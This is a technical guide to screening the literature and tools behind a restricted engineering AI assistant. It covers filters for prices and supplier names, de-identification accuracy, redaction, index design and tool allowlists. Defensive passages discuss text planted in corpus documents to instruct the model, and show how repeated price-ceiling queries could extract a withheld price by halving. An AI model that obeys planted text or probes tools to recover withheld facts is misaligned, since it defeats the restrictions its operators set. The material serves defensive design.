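A program can find sections 1, 14 and 15 by their headings and delete them with little loss to a designer. Section 8 is harder to filter because authorities set the limits it lists. The US legal limit for acetone is 1,000 parts per million averaged over a working day, and the EU's reference value is 500. An engineer sizing an extraction fan needs one of those numbers and needs to know where it applies. The number is a tolerated fact under the firm's rules, but a filter that removes everything regulatory would delete it.

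### Standards, cost studies and best-available-techniques documents

A typical engineering standard starts with the committee or organisation responsible, then gives technical requirements and test methods, and may end with rules on marking and certification. European standards that support a particular law usually have an annex that matches each clause to a legal requirement. Designers generally don't need this annex, but it may be most of what someone planning certification wants from the document.

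Cost studies usually start with a process design, including flows of material and energy and a list of equipment with sizes. The estimators then add vendor quotes, wages, fuel prices and an index that brings old prices up to date. For a rough estimate, they often scale the cost $C$ of a known piece of equipment with its capacity $Q$:

$$C_2 = C_1\left(\frac{Q_2}{Q_1}\right)^{0.6}$$

By this rule, doubling the capacity multiplies the cost by about 1.5. A filter that removes every price does not remove the rule, so the assistant can still work out that one large vessel is cheaper than two small ones. The power-supply firm would accept this because it allows cost bands.

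The European Union publishes reference documents on *best available techniques* for reducing pollution in industries such as cement, glass and chemicals. Authorities use the documents' formal conclusions when they set the conditions in a plant's permit. The entry for each technique follows a standard set of headings. Several are technical, including the description, the operating data and the limits on where the technique works. Others cover economics, the "driving force for implementation" (often a law or a subsidy) and example plants, which may be named. These documents are therefore fairly easy to split by heading, even though their whole purpose is regulatory. However, splitting them this way doesn't separate out all the regulatory content, because an emissions figure in the operating data may also end up in a permit.

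### Facts that are technical and institutional at once

Sometimes no cut separates the institutional fact from the technical one, because they are the same words.

A trade name can be the only specification in a document. For example, an engineer can identify the polymer in Nafion 117, a common fuel cell membrane, from its name, along with its acid content (the "11") and its thickness of 7 thousandths of an inch (the "7"). A filter that replaces the name with "a polymer membrane" removes the information needed to predict the membrane's resistance. Inconel 718, a nickel alloy, is easier to handle because a builder can substitute its neutral designation, UNS N07718. Antibodies may have no neutral name. In an example from Vasilevsky and colleagues, "polyclonal anti-HDAC4 from Santa Cruz" matched exactly one product in that company's catalogue. Without the company's name, the phrase could describe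 many products that behave differently.

**Code clauses.** Many US states have written the pressure-vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers into law, so its design rules are also legal requirements. For a cylindrical shell, the code gives the minimum wall thickness as

$$t=\frac{PR}{SE-0.6P}$$

where $P$ is the pressure, $R$ the inner radius, $S$ the allowable stress of the metal and $E$ the efficiency of the welded joint. $E$ depends partly on inspection. For the best type of joint it is 1.0 if the manufacturer X-rays the welds fully and 0.7 if the manufacturer doesn't X-ray them at all. Take a vessel with a radius of 500 mm, a pressure of 2 MPa and an allowable stress of 138 MPa. With full inspection the wall has to be 7.3 mm thick, and without inspection 10.5 mm. A builder who removes the inspection rules because they are procedural leaves the assistant with a formula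 it can't use. If the builder keeps them, the assistant learns that 3.2 mm of extra steel lets the manufacturer avoid an inspection. That is ordinary engineering judgement, and it is also the kind of fact about checks that the safety argument would withhold.

**Prices as results.** In a cost study, the price may be the finding. In an invented example, electrolyser A uses 50 kWh of electricity to make a kilogram of hydrogen and B uses 56 kWh, but A's equipment adds $1.20 to the cost of each kilogram and B's adds $0.90. With electricity at 4 cents per kWh, B is cheaper, at $3.14 against $3.20. At 8 cents, A is cheaper, at $5.20 against $5.38. A filter that deletes the dollar figures would remove this result. An editor who understood the study could keep most of it by writing that A is the better choice when 6 kWh of electricity costs more than the difference in equipment cost, but a program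 that searches for dollar signs could not.

Ratios can sometimes be kept as written. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its system for exchanging questions and answers between AI systems would cut the cost of a reactor review from $89 million to between $21 million and $44 million. It also gives the saving as 50–77%, which a reader can use without the dollar amounts. To check the estimate, a reader would need the wages and hours used to calculate it.

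### Nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers wrote much of their technical record for a regulator. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* describes ADAMS, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's document archive, which holds more than 3 million documents (about 53 million pages) on the history of every US reactor since 1980. The databases at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, contain about 2 billion pages. Pacific Gas and Electric, which owns the plant, filed an application of roughly 3,000 pages to extend its operating life.

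Staff at Diablo Canyon search these records with Neutron, a retrieval assistant from the start-up Atomic Canyon. The company trained its own embedding models on ADAMS because commercial models handled nuclear terminology poorly. The enterprise version runs behind the owner's firewall. The plant began using Neutron regularly in August 2025, according to a PG&E representative in KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon’s future to an independent safety committee* (2026).

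Neutron has a closed corpus, but its users want the regulatory content, including the earlier NRC submissions they need when preparing a change to the plant's licence. They also want to ask about a valve and get its entire history, since a fault in a single valve once led to an investigation of 181 working days. That history probably mixes test results with suppliers, work orders and correspondence. Atomic Canyon (2026) has since offered plants across North America a shared assistant that also covers technical, regulatory and operating records together. Removing institutional facts would make either system much less useful.

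Regulatory and technical material are mixed throughout the NRC's files on advanced reactors. Dave and colleagues used an open-weight language model (one that anyone can download) to classify 1,236 documents from those files. Structural engineering came up in 647 documents and the behaviour of heat and coolant in 606, while 69% of the documents were responses to the regulator's questions. Dropping those responses would leave about 380 documents and remove a great deal of engineering analysis. The shares are approximate because a model did the sorting, and they cover only recent reactor designs.

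A mock review in the same study mixes technical values and regulatory citations in a single answer. An AI system in the regulator's role asks for the settings of a fault detector that weighs each new sensor reading until it has enough evidence to raise an alarm. The applicant's system gives a 1% false-alarm probability, a 1% chance of missing a fault and a window of 100 samples, and cites an NRC guide and an industry standard to justify them. If a filter deleted the citations and kept the numbers, readers couldn't tell why 1% was good enough. Real safety analyses also tie technical values to regulations. For an accident that drains the coolant, US rules cap the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel at 1,204 °C. A designer who doesn't know the cap can't tell whether a calculated 1,100 °C is acceptable.

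The worst problem for the safety argument is that a model can learn how the regulator works from individually harmless documents. Dave and colleagues report which subjects dominate the files, which rule the documents cite most (118 times) and how applicants usually settle a question, for instance by supplying an analysis or revising a section. No single letter contains all of this information. Even if a filter removed every official's name and every rule number, the remaining questions and answers would still show what reviewers examine and what satisfies them. The power-supply firm put this kind of information at the top of its forbidden list.

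The public archive has already been screened, but in a way that suits this purpose poorly. Applicants can have trade secrets and commercial or financial information withheld from the public files. This removes some prices, but it also removes design data that an engineer would want and leaves most of the approval process visible.

A builder who needs a nuclear assistant without institutional facts would probably do better to leave out the licensing files and start from physics papers, materials tests and tables of how neutrons interact with nuclei. The assistant could then help calculate how a core behaves, but it couldn't answer questions about what happened to the valve at Diablo Canyon.

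## Choosing and screening the literature

Leaving the licensing files out of a nuclear corpus is already a form of screening, and it takes the least work because nobody has to read the files first. The full procedure has six steps. The builder admits sources by type, drops parts of each document, looks for passages with restricted facts in what remains, redacts or removes those passages, has people read a sample, and logs each decision. The order matters mainly because it saves work, since each step leaves less text for the slower ones that follow.

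### Admitting sources and dropping parts

Choosing documents by type is often the only way to exclude facts that a filter can't recognise, such as an approval procedure described in ordinary prose. Most such text is in a few types of document, including quality manuals, review minutes and letters to test laboratories. The power-supply firm from the earlier example can refuse all of these, admit textbooks and research papers fairly freely, and check standards, datasheets and application notes most closely.

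Most collections select by topic instead. *A domain-adapted retrieval-augmented framework for transparent Earth system assessment* (Kart Tokmak, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for climate researchers that runs a Boolean query (search terms joined by AND and OR) on three publication databases. The query yielded 12,834 documents from 2024. A similar query for "switching power supply" would bring in market surveys along with circuit papers, and the databases may label both as "articles". A builder can spot this problem by reading 20 or 30 titles from each document type admitted. If the builder excludes a type that designers need, the mistake shows only later, when the assistant can't answer their questions.

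Kart Tokmak and colleagues obtained the full text of 3,634 documents and kept only the abstracts of the rest. Abstracts are fairly safe to admit because authors seldom name suppliers there, although the abstract of a cost study may well give a price. *H-MAPS* (Nishikawa and Kato, 2026) describes a literature assistant that indexes only titles and abstracts. Such a corpus would lack much of what an engineer needs, because most dimensions, settings and material properties are in the body of a paper.

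Dropping parts of a paper works best when the publisher has labelled them. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a search service for life-science papers that reads each paper as XML, a format with labelled sections. The service keeps the body paragraphs and discards the references, front matter and back matter. This removes most affiliations, funding notes and acknowledgements without a program having to judge individual sentences. However, the service then attaches the paper's metadata to every excerpt so that the assistant can cite it, which may bring author names back in. In H-MAPS, the database of titles, authors and links takes up 50.1 GB, more than twice the size of the search index.

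PDFs have no such labels, so a parser has to infer where sections begin, and a mistake can attach the acknowledgements to the conclusions. A builder can catch many of these errors by searching the finished corpus for "funded by", "we thank" and the @ sign. A text filter can't find a price in a scanned quotation, so a builder whose model accepts images should remove the images or convert them to text before filtering. The builder also has to delete the same material from any stored parent document.

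### Finding the restricted passages

The simplest detectors are rules. Matching a currency sign followed by a digit finds most prices, and matching against a list of names finds known suppliers and staff.

De-identification, the removal of identifying details from medical records, is the closest task with good measurements. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) reviews two decades of it. Rules work very well when they have a good list to match against. At South London and Maudsley, an NHS trust, the software takes each patient's name from the records system and searches for it in the patient's notes, with 98% recall and 98% precision (the share of flagged items that really are restricted). The power-supply firm could search for names from its staff directory and purchasing ledger in the same way.

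Rules don't work well outside the setting they were written for, though. One early program reached 97% recall and 75% precision at its best, but when other teams moved it to a new language, recall was at most 76% and precision at most 23%.

Keyword lists catch more but are less precise. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology, and their final list had 6,178 terms. In tests it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44–58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. On the harder of the two test sets, those figures imply that it flagged roughly 69% of the harmless documents. Many of the harmless documents were general biology papers, or web pages that the list had already flagged, so the list does much better on ordinary text. A list of commercial words would have the same problem with an engineering corpus, because "charge",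 "order" and "rate" all have technical meanings.

A classifier can recheck what the list flags. O'Brien and colleagues ran their classifier on sections of each document and removed the whole document if any section scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. They preferred removing too much to removing too little. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The classifier need not be large. Rathi and Radford compared detectors of medical words using F1, a score that combines recall and precision. A small model they trained on suitable text scored 0.894, while a larger general-purpose one scored 0.812. They also found that a poor classifier can still make a useful filter if the builder lowers its threshold and accepts more false positives. This second finding concerns training data and held only when the model being trained used enough compute, so it may not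 apply to a searchable corpus.

The last option is to give a general language model instructions and a few examples. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification in a single center multi-specialty* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with dedicated software and with clinicians on 3,650 records from a British hospital group. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification in Emergency Department* reports on a small model, Mistral 7B, adapted to the task.

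| Filter | Material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (Kuo and colleagues) | Hospital records | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| Microsoft Azure's de-identification service (same study) | Hospital records | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4 with ten examples (same study) | Hospital records | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3 8B with five examples (same study) | Hospital records | 99.0% | 7.7% |
| Keyword list (O'Brien and colleagues), harder test set | Biology papers and web pages | 98.2% | 44.0% |

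Llama's results show why recall alone is a poor target. Only about one in thirteen of the items it deleted was an identifier, and the others included diagnoses and symptoms.

Counting methods differ too. The Mistral study counts whole notes and reports 93.3% recall, or 99.2% for names alone. Counting by note is stricter than counting by word, because one missed item makes the whole note count as a miss. A builder can compare two products' figures only if both count the same thing.

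A builder would probably get worse results than these when filtering out institutional facts. The results apply fairly directly to staff names, since 6,870 of the 6,901 names in the British records belonged to health professionals rather than patients. But names, dates and telephone numbers have recognisable forms, unlike a sentence about which test results reviewers take on trust. There seem to be no published accuracy figures for filtering such sentences. Hospitals also don't rely on the filter alone. Ford and colleagues judge the remaining risk to be very low for records in secure environments, where approved researchers usually have to report any identifier they come across.

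A filter can also have a good average score and still miss most facts of one kind. One program in the British study, AnonCAT, initially caught only 23.6% of telephone numbers, because it didn't recognize the formats of the hospitals' internal extensions and pager numbers. GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.949 on pathology reports that followed a template, but 0.672 on free-form reports of bone and joint X-rays. The firm should therefore measure recall separately for prices, names, ordering steps and approval procedures, and for each type of document.

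### What a good filter leaves behind

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 passages, 8% of which carry restricted facts, and the filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 3%. These numbers are assumptions, although the recall equals that of the Azure service. The filter then leaves in

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.08 \times (1-0.95) = 4{,}000$$

restricted passages, and removes

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.92 \times 0.03 = 27{,}600$$

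harmless ones. More than a quarter of everything it removes is harmless, even though 3% sounds small, because harmless passages are so much more numerous.

The 4,000 restricted passages left after screening make up about 0.45% of the remaining corpus. If the system picked 20 passages at random for each question, at least one restricted passage would reach the model in about 9% of questions. In practice, a question about prices brings up passages about prices, so anyone looking for restricted facts will find restricted passages far more often than that.

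Lowering the filter's threshold catches more restricted passages but also removes more harmless ones. If it raised recall to 99% and the false-positive rate to 10%, the filter would miss 800 restricted passages and remove 92,000 harmless ones. The firm might accept that if the restricted passages contained approval procedures, but it would not be worthwhile if they contained old prices.

Counting passages understates the problem in one respect, because a fact leaks if even one statement of it survives. Suppose that a fact appears in $k$ places and the filter catches each with probability $r$, its recall. The filter catches all of them with probability $r^k$, so the fact survives with probability

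$$P = 1 - r^k.$$

If a supplier's name appears in 50 application notes, a filter with 99% recall has about a 39% chance of missing it in at least one of them, since $0.99^{50}$ is about 0.61. With 95% recall, the chance is 92%. Lowering it to 5% would require a recall of about 99.9%, which is higher than the clinicians achieved.

The formula assumes that misses are independent, meaning that catching one copy makes the filter no more likely to catch the next. But real misses cluster, so if all 50 notes have the same footer, the filter will probably catch every copy or none, and the name has a 1% chance of surviving.

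For a given average recall, clustering doesn't change the average number of surviving passages, but it makes fewer facts leak than the formula predicts. With 1,000 facts in 50 places each, about 500 passages survive on average either way. If the misses are independent, those passages contain about 395 different facts, mostly once each. If the misses cluster completely, they contain ten facts with 50 copies each.

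The facts that leak tend to be of the same kind, so a filter's average recall can be misleading. AnonCAT's initial recall for internal telephone numbers was 23.6%. At that rate, a number that appeared in two places would survive in at least one of them about 94% of the time, even if the misses were independent. A builder who put the filter's average recall into the formula would get a reasonable estimate for most facts but a badly wrong one for internal telephone numbers.

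Removing duplicate and near-duplicate text lowers $k$. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes doing this before training to make the model less likely to memorise the text. Removing duplicates won't remove a fact that ten authors each state in their own words. Cutting documents into overlapping passages raises $k$ a little. Kart Tokmak and colleagues use passages of up to 800 characters that share 100 characters with their neighbours, so a name in the shared part appears in two passages.

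### Redacting or removing

Once the filter has flagged a passage, the builder can delete all of it or only the restricted words. Rathi and Radford found that deleting only the restricted words from training data removed as much medical ability as filtering whole documents, while preserving more ability in biology. Doing the same in a searchable corpus should likewise keep more of the useful text.

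Redaction has to cover whole phrases. Rathi and Radford extended each label in their examples to neighbouring words, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count as medical, not just "catheter". Likewise, a filter that blanks "Abcam" but leaves the catalogue number "ab37144" hides very little.

The builder must also decide what to put in place of removed text. Ford and colleagues describe a method called Hidden in Plain Sight, which replaces each real name with an invented one. If the filter misses a name, the reader can't tell it from the invented ones around it. This could work for staff names, but it would be a mistake for prices, because the assistant would compare designs using made-up figures. A cost band or a plain label such as "price removed" is better for prices.

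A language model can do the redacting, but it may change other words as well. Gemma 7B, the worst performer in Kuo and colleagues' comparison, added invented medical history to the records. A changed digit in a table of allowable stresses would be harder to notice and could do more damage. *EMBL AI Librarian* describes a system in which the model returns the numbers of relevant sentences and ordinary software copies the sentences. A redacting model could similarly return only the positions of the words to cut, so that it could not rewrite anything.

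Sometimes the reader can work out the missing words from the rest. Suppose that an application note gives the price of a transformer, and the filter blanks it. Elsewhere the note mentions that parts for 50 prototype boards cost $1,150, and that the transformers, one per board, made up 40% of that. The transformer's price is then

$$\frac{0.40 \times 1150}{50} = 9.20$$

dollars. The same thing happens in any table with one blank cell and a total. Statistical agencies deal with it by blanking a second cell, so that subtraction gives only the sum of the two. A builder can do this too, or delete the totals, at the cost of more harmless content. Relative statements cause trouble as well. If the corpus still mentions that a ferrite core costs a third as much as a nanocrystalline one, a single surviving price reveals both.

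The model can fill other gaps using what it learned in training. If a paper mentions a SmartLab diffractometer with the maker's name blanked, many models will still know that Rigaku makes it. Combinations of details can also identify an organisation. Ford and colleagues give the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift, and warn that linking several records of one patient increases the risk. Similarly, "the only accredited laboratory in the county with a ten-metre test chamber" could identify the laboratory, but a name filter would not flag it.

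A builder can test for this weakness by having the assistant's own language model fill in a sample of the blanks. If the model often gets them right, the builder should remove the whole passage. Removing passages won't eliminate the pattern described earlier in the nuclear files, where hundreds of letters together show what satisfies a regulator. The builder can eliminate that pattern only by excluding that type of document.

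### Human review and the log

People catch what the software's designers didn't anticipate, but they also overlook things. The clinicians in Kuo and colleagues' study missed 1.4% of the identifying words. Every disagreement between two of them arose because one had overlooked a word, and they agreed on what it was once someone pointed it out. A second reader therefore helps more than a longer rulebook, at least for names and numbers. Reviewers of approval procedures would probably also disagree about the classification, because the line between technical and procedural content is less clear.

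In the example above, the filter removes 103,600 passages. Checking each for 30 seconds would take one person about 860 hours, so reviewers should read samples instead. They should sample both the removed and the kept passages, because the two samples reveal different errors. A reviewer who reads 1,000 random kept passages will find only four or five with restricted facts, so the sample must be fairly large to support any claim about recall.

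The builder should draw the kept sample without using the filter's scores. Glarou and Jaggi point out a similar weakness in their own work. The classifier that selected the training data also divided up some of the test data, so any type of text it fails to recognise could be missing from both.

Reviewers' corrections can also make the filter worse at detecting other classes. Kuo and colleagues retrained AnonCAT on 365 examples and added some new categories. Its recall for telephone numbers rose to 98.7%, but its recall for names fell from 98.1% to 78.5%, possibly because the new training overwrote some of the old. The builder therefore has to measure every class again after any change.

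For each document, the log should record its source, its version, the rule or person that admitted it, and what the screening removed. A builder who finds a faulty rule can then rescreen only the documents it affected. *EMBL AI Librarian* also keeps the query that produced each piece of evidence, so an auditor can trace a leaked price back to the search that found it. Because a log of deletions is a list of restricted facts, the assistant must have no access to it. Each indexed passage should match exactly one log entry, which makes gaps in the log easy to find.

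### Snapshot or live index

All of this assumes that the builder has the documents before anyone asks a question, as with a snapshot like the one in H-MAPS. Its index covers about 14 million papers and, with the metadata, takes up about 71 GB on the user's own computer. Searches work offline and no query leaves the machine. Nishikawa and Kato chose this design for the user's privacy, but it also suits a builder who wants to screen and test the collection and know that the tested version is the one in use.

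*EMBL AI Librarian* keeps no index of its own. It turns each question into up to seven keyword queries and runs them on the current contents of Europe PMC, a public database with 11.9 million full-text articles. Its developers argue that a private index is expensive to build and serve (OpenScholar's takes up about 744 GB), and that people can inspect a keyword query more easily than a match between numerical representations of text. They are right about the query, but when an assistant must be restricted to approved literature, it matters more that people can inspect the documents, and nobody can do that in advance with a live index.

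The builder of a live system can still filter results as they arrive. In the developers' tests, each query could return 50 papers and each paper could supply up to 16 paragraphs, so a single question could involve 5,600 paragraphs. At the rates assumed earlier, about 450 of them would contain restricted facts, and the filter would miss around 22. No person could check the results before the model read them. The filter's position also matters, because the language model that writes the queries also reads the candidate paragraphs to select the evidence. A filter placed after that step would keep restricted facts from the assistant but not from this model.

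A live index also makes tests hard to repeat. An assistant may fail to find a price on Monday and find it on Friday, after someone deposits a new paper. But a snapshot goes out of date, and users who need last month's results will look for them elsewhere.

The system of Kart Tokmak and colleagues falls in between. It searches the outside databases periodically, for instance every quarter, and stores the results in a local collection that the assistant searches. Users can see which sources are preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed). This is probably the best arrangement for a restricted assistant, as long as the builder screens each batch before the assistant can search it.

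### Updates, retractions and planted text

Each update to the corpus lets in more restricted passages. If the firm adds 10,000 passages a quarter and the earlier rates hold, the filter will miss about 40 restricted passages each time, or 800 over five years. Many will repeat facts already in the corpus, which raises $k$. New documents may also use formats the filter hasn't processed before, so its recall may fall even if the filter itself is unchanged.

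Duplicates are easy to miss at this stage. A preprint and its journal version usually have different DOIs (the identifiers that publishers assign to papers), so matching by DOI alone keeps both. Kart Tokmak and colleagues also compare other metadata.

Retracted papers are a problem of accuracy rather than leakage, but screening can make it worse. Publishers often announce a retraction in a separate notice or by adding a word to the title. A builder who drops front matter and refuses notices because they name people and institutions may keep the paper without the warning. A snapshot updated quarterly could also keep supplying a paper for three months after its retraction. Builders can catch these papers sooner by checking the corpus more than once a quarter against a public list, such as the Retraction Watch database, and matching papers by DOI. They can then delete the paper's passages and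 leave a short neutral entry giving its title and date of retraction. Without that entry, the assistant may still accept the paper's result from later papers that cite it. Withdrawn editions of standards need the same treatment, since an engineer might otherwise design to an old limit.

Deleting a paper isn't enough if the system has stored anything derived from it. *ScholarStack* (2026) describes a system that turns papers into individual statements, links between them, and summaries across several papers. Each record has a version and points to its evidence, so when a source changes, the builder knows which other records to recheck. The system keeps earlier versions, so the builder can find out what an old answer relied on. A new summary doesn't count as verified just because its sources were. New summaries should also be screened even if their sources passed, because a summary of ten harmless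 passages can contain a restricted fact that none of them states.

Filters for prices and names do nothing against planted instructions. The builder can refuse documents of unknown origin and delay adding new preprints, which gives other readers time to notice something odd. The builder can also compare the text a program extracts from a file with the text a person sees on the page, and hold back any file where they differ. With a live index, the builder can't do any of these checks in advance, and anyone who can get a paper into the index can put text in front of the model.

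The screening model is also exposed to planted instructions, because it reads every document before anyone has cleared it. It should therefore have no tools and no way to change the corpus directly. If it can return only a label and a list of positions to cut, a planted instruction can at worst make it mislabel some passages, which reviewers may find in their sample.

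## Choosing simulators, parts databases and other tools

A tool produces new text at every call, so a builder can't screen its output once, as they could a document, and has to approve in advance what its answers may contain. The builder does this with a tool allowlist, which records, for each permitted call, which inputs the assistant may send and which output fields the model may read. Software between the model and the tool enforces the list by refusing any other call, rejecting inputs outside the permitted range and deleting every output field that isn't listed.

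### Calls, inputs and output fields

Suppose the power-supply firm's assistant looks up a 180 µH inductor. If the allowlist permits parts lookup without further limits, the model receives the distributor's whole record. The record below is invented but much like real ones.

| Field | Distributor's record | What the model should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Inductance | 180 µH | 180 µH |
| Saturation current | 3.4 A | 3.4 A |
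| Maker and part number | Given | The same |
| Price | $2.84 for one, $1.66 each for 1,000 | "Medium" |
| Stock | 4,312 | "Available" |
| Factory lead time | 14 weeks | Nothing |
| Description | "Best seller, ships today from Ohio" | Nothing |
| Web address | The distributor's product page | Nothing |

Two systems can offer the same lookup under the same name but give the model very different facts. The list should name the fields to keep rather than the fields to drop, because a distributor may add a new field at any time.

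An agent's summary can omit most of the data its tools return, so the tools can't be judged from the summary alone. *Large Language Model Agent for User-Friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (Liang, Groll and Sin, 2026) describes a language model connected to AVEVA Process Simulation, a commercial program for designing chemical plants. The paper includes a table of the permitted tools with their inputs and outputs. One tool returns every variable of a chosen piece of equipment. When the agent summarised a column that separates methanol from water, it read 356 of the simulation's 2,006 variables and reported 24 to the user, about a fifteenth of what it had read.

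That did no harm with a methanol column, but the same call could have returned the price of steam if an engineer had entered it as a variable. Another tool in the table takes a list of named variables, which suits a restricted assistant better because software can check the names before the call runs.

Tool descriptions and error messages can also expose identifying details to the model. The model usually reads a description of each tool before it makes any call, and a description such as "finds the cheapest offer on Chemspace" already names a marketplace. An error message from a distributor's service might include the firm's account number. The assistant needs some error messages to correct its calls, so the builder can translate them into a fixed set, such as "value out of range" and "no match".

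A tool's inputs need limits too. *EAA* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates an X-ray microscope at Argonne's Advanced Photon Source. The tools that control the instrument check that inputs such as motor positions are within reasonable limits, and if they aren't, the tool returns an error and the agent revises the call. These checks are meant to prevent damage to the instrument, but the same kind of check can restrict what an assistant asks. A parts lookup that accepts only an inductance between 1 µH and 10 mH gives the assistant much less freedom than one that accepts any text.

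Both systems support the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. It lets an agent query a server for a list of its tools and how to call them. If another organisation runs the server, that organisation can add a tool without warning. The allowlist should therefore name each approved tool and its version, not just the server.

### What each type of tool carries

**Physics and process simulators** are usually the easiest tools to approve, because they mostly solve equations. They can also be very useful without any institutional facts. In *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulator of drug crystallisation. A user whose process cooled at 5.25 °C per hour wanted crystals with a median size of 50 µm. GPT-4o alone suggested slower cooling, at perhaps 3 °C per hour. With the simulator,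 the agents compared the two rates, found that faster cooling gave larger crystals, and recommended cooling faster than 5.25 °C per hour. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their system, so it doesn't show how often a simulator reverses the advice.

Most of the institutional facts in a simulator are in the material around its equations. Many process simulators let engineers attach prices to steam, cooling water and electricity, and some come with default prices. The builder should delete the price field and return energy use without its cost, because the price can be calculated from the two together.

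Circuit simulators have a similar problem with names. Su, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Real Schematics*, simulate a transistor driver with a model called "ti_ucc27714_enable_port", after a Texas Instruments part. Manufacturers' model files also tend to begin with comments that give the company's name and the revision date. A builder can rename the models and remove the comments without affecting the simulation. The power-supply firm doesn't need to do this because it tolerates manufacturers' names.

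Many **property databases** contain more than harmless data such as densities and boiling points. PubChem, a large public database of chemicals, also lists sellers, patents and regulatory classifications. The allowlist should permit lookups of individual properties, preferably from a frozen copy, but never whole pages.

**Parts catalogues** return records like the inductor's above, and the electronics example below covers them in detail.

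**Cost estimators** are designed to produce restricted facts, using the same kinds of prices and wages as published cost studies. Designers still need some idea of cost. Liang and colleagues' agent, which had no cost tool, suggested adding two to five stages to the methanol column. The researchers marked the suggestion down because it ignored the extra investment. A tool that reported only the percentage increase in the column's cost would have supplied the missing information. An estimator can also use prices internally and return only a ranking of the candidate designs by cost.

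**Synthesis planners** work backwards from a target molecule to simpler ones, and usually stop when every remaining compound is for sale. The assistant can therefore infer from a complete route that its starting materials are sold, even if the route lists no seller or price. The builder can replace the planner's commercial catalogue with a list of the firm's own stock. The planner could instead stop at molecules below a certain size, which would reveal nothing about the market, but the route might then start from a compound nobody makes.

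Some planners also accept a maximum price per gram as an input, which can reveal prices that the output omits. Suppose a compound costs between $0 and $1,024 per gram. The assistant asks for a route that uses the compound with a ceiling of $512, then tries $256 if the planner returns a route or $768 if it doesn't, and so on. Each call halves the range, so ten calls find the price to within a dollar ($1024/2^{10}=1$). The builder should fix the ceiling at one value or remove the input.

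### ChemCrow's tools as an exercise

ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, is useful for practising tool selection because its developers published what each tool does and where its data comes from. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) report connecting GPT-4 to 18 tools, but they describe 19. A builder might want to keep prices, suppliers, ordering and legal status from the model.

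| Tool | What comes back | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, FuncGroups, SMILES2Weight | A similarity score, a list of chemical groups, a molecular weight | Pass |
| NameRXN, ReactionPredict | A reaction's name and code, a predicted product | Pass |
| Name2CAS, ExplosiveCheck | A registry number, an explosive-hazard rating | Pass |
| Name2SMILES | The structure as a line of text, from Chemspace if possible | Change the source to a copy of PubChem |
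| LitSearch | Answers with references | Pass if it searches only the screened corpus |
| ModifyMol | A variant of a molecule, made from building blocks that suppliers sell | Replace the supplier's catalogue |
| ReactionPlanner | A route with conditions and solvents | Replace any catalogue it uses as a stopping point |
| SafetySummary | Hazards, handling, environmental risks, legal status | Remove legal status |
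| PatentCheck | Whether a patent covers the molecule | Show the answer to the user only |
| ControlledChemicalCheck | A match with chemical-weapons lists, or a similarity warning | Run it outside the model |
| Human | Whatever the user types | Pass, but delete the text after the session |
| ReactionExecute | Errors and a success message from a robotic laboratory | Leave the launch to a chemist |
| SMILES2Price | Whether the molecule is for sale, and its lowest price | Fail |
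| WebSearch | Extracts from the first page of Google results | Fail |
| Python REPL | Anything the program can reach | Fail as published |

Seven tools pass unchanged, three fail, and nine need a change or a condition. An allowlist of names alone would misclassify most of those nine. SMILES2Weight and SMILES2Price have almost the same name and take the same input, but only one returns a restricted fact.

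The builder can keep the first step of SMILES2Price, which checks whether a molecule is in a database of purchasable compounds, and drop the second, which gets the lowest price from Chemspace. The tool would then report only availability. The check uses a *Bloom filter*, which stores the database as a long row of bits instead of a list, and runs without a web request. The filter never misses a molecule that is in the database, but it occasionally reports one that isn't. Nobody can extract the full list of compounds from the filter, although the assistant can still test molecules one at a time.

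ControlledChemicalCheck has to stay, since it stops the agent when someone asks for a chemical weapon or a listed precursor. ChemCrow already runs the check automatically when a user asks for a synthesis. A builder can keep the check automatic, have ordinary software block the request, and withhold the lists and similarity scores from the model.

SafetySummary lets GPT-4 fill gaps from its training when PubChem lacks the data, as long as it says so. Removing the legal-status field would not stop the model from writing about the law in another field. The builder should turn off the gap-filling and have the tool return "no data" instead.

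ChemCrow's ReactionExecute tool returns almost no restricted facts but starts a real experiment, so a builder who checked only its output fields would approve it. ChemCrow asks the user for permission before starting the experiment, which is a sensible minimum.

It is hard to say how much these changes would reduce usefulness. Four chemists compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 on 14 tasks and generally preferred ChemCrow, especially on the harder ones. But GPT-4 had no tools, so the result doesn't show how much the price or web tools contributed. The effect of losing Python is easier to see. ChemCrow used it to clean a data set and train a model that suggested a new light-absorbing molecule. The user wanted peak absorption at 369 nm, and the molecule chemists then made had its peak at 336 nm. A narrower tool that fits a model to a table could probably have done this job without giving the agent a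 general programming environment.

### One converter, four sources of parts

The power-supply firm now needs a buck converter, a circuit that steps a voltage down. It must turn 24–36 V into 12 V at 2 A, which is also one of the test cases of Su and colleagues. The designer can size the main inductor without any catalogue, from

$$L=\frac{V_{out}(V_{in}-V_{out})}{\Delta I\, f\, V_{in}}$$

where $f$ is the switching frequency and $\Delta I$ is the permitted ripple in the inductor's current. With 36 V in, 12 V out, 80 kHz and a ripple of 0.6 A, $L$ is 167 µH. The assistant needs parts data only when it has to choose a real inductor, transistor and controller. Four recent systems get that data in different ways.

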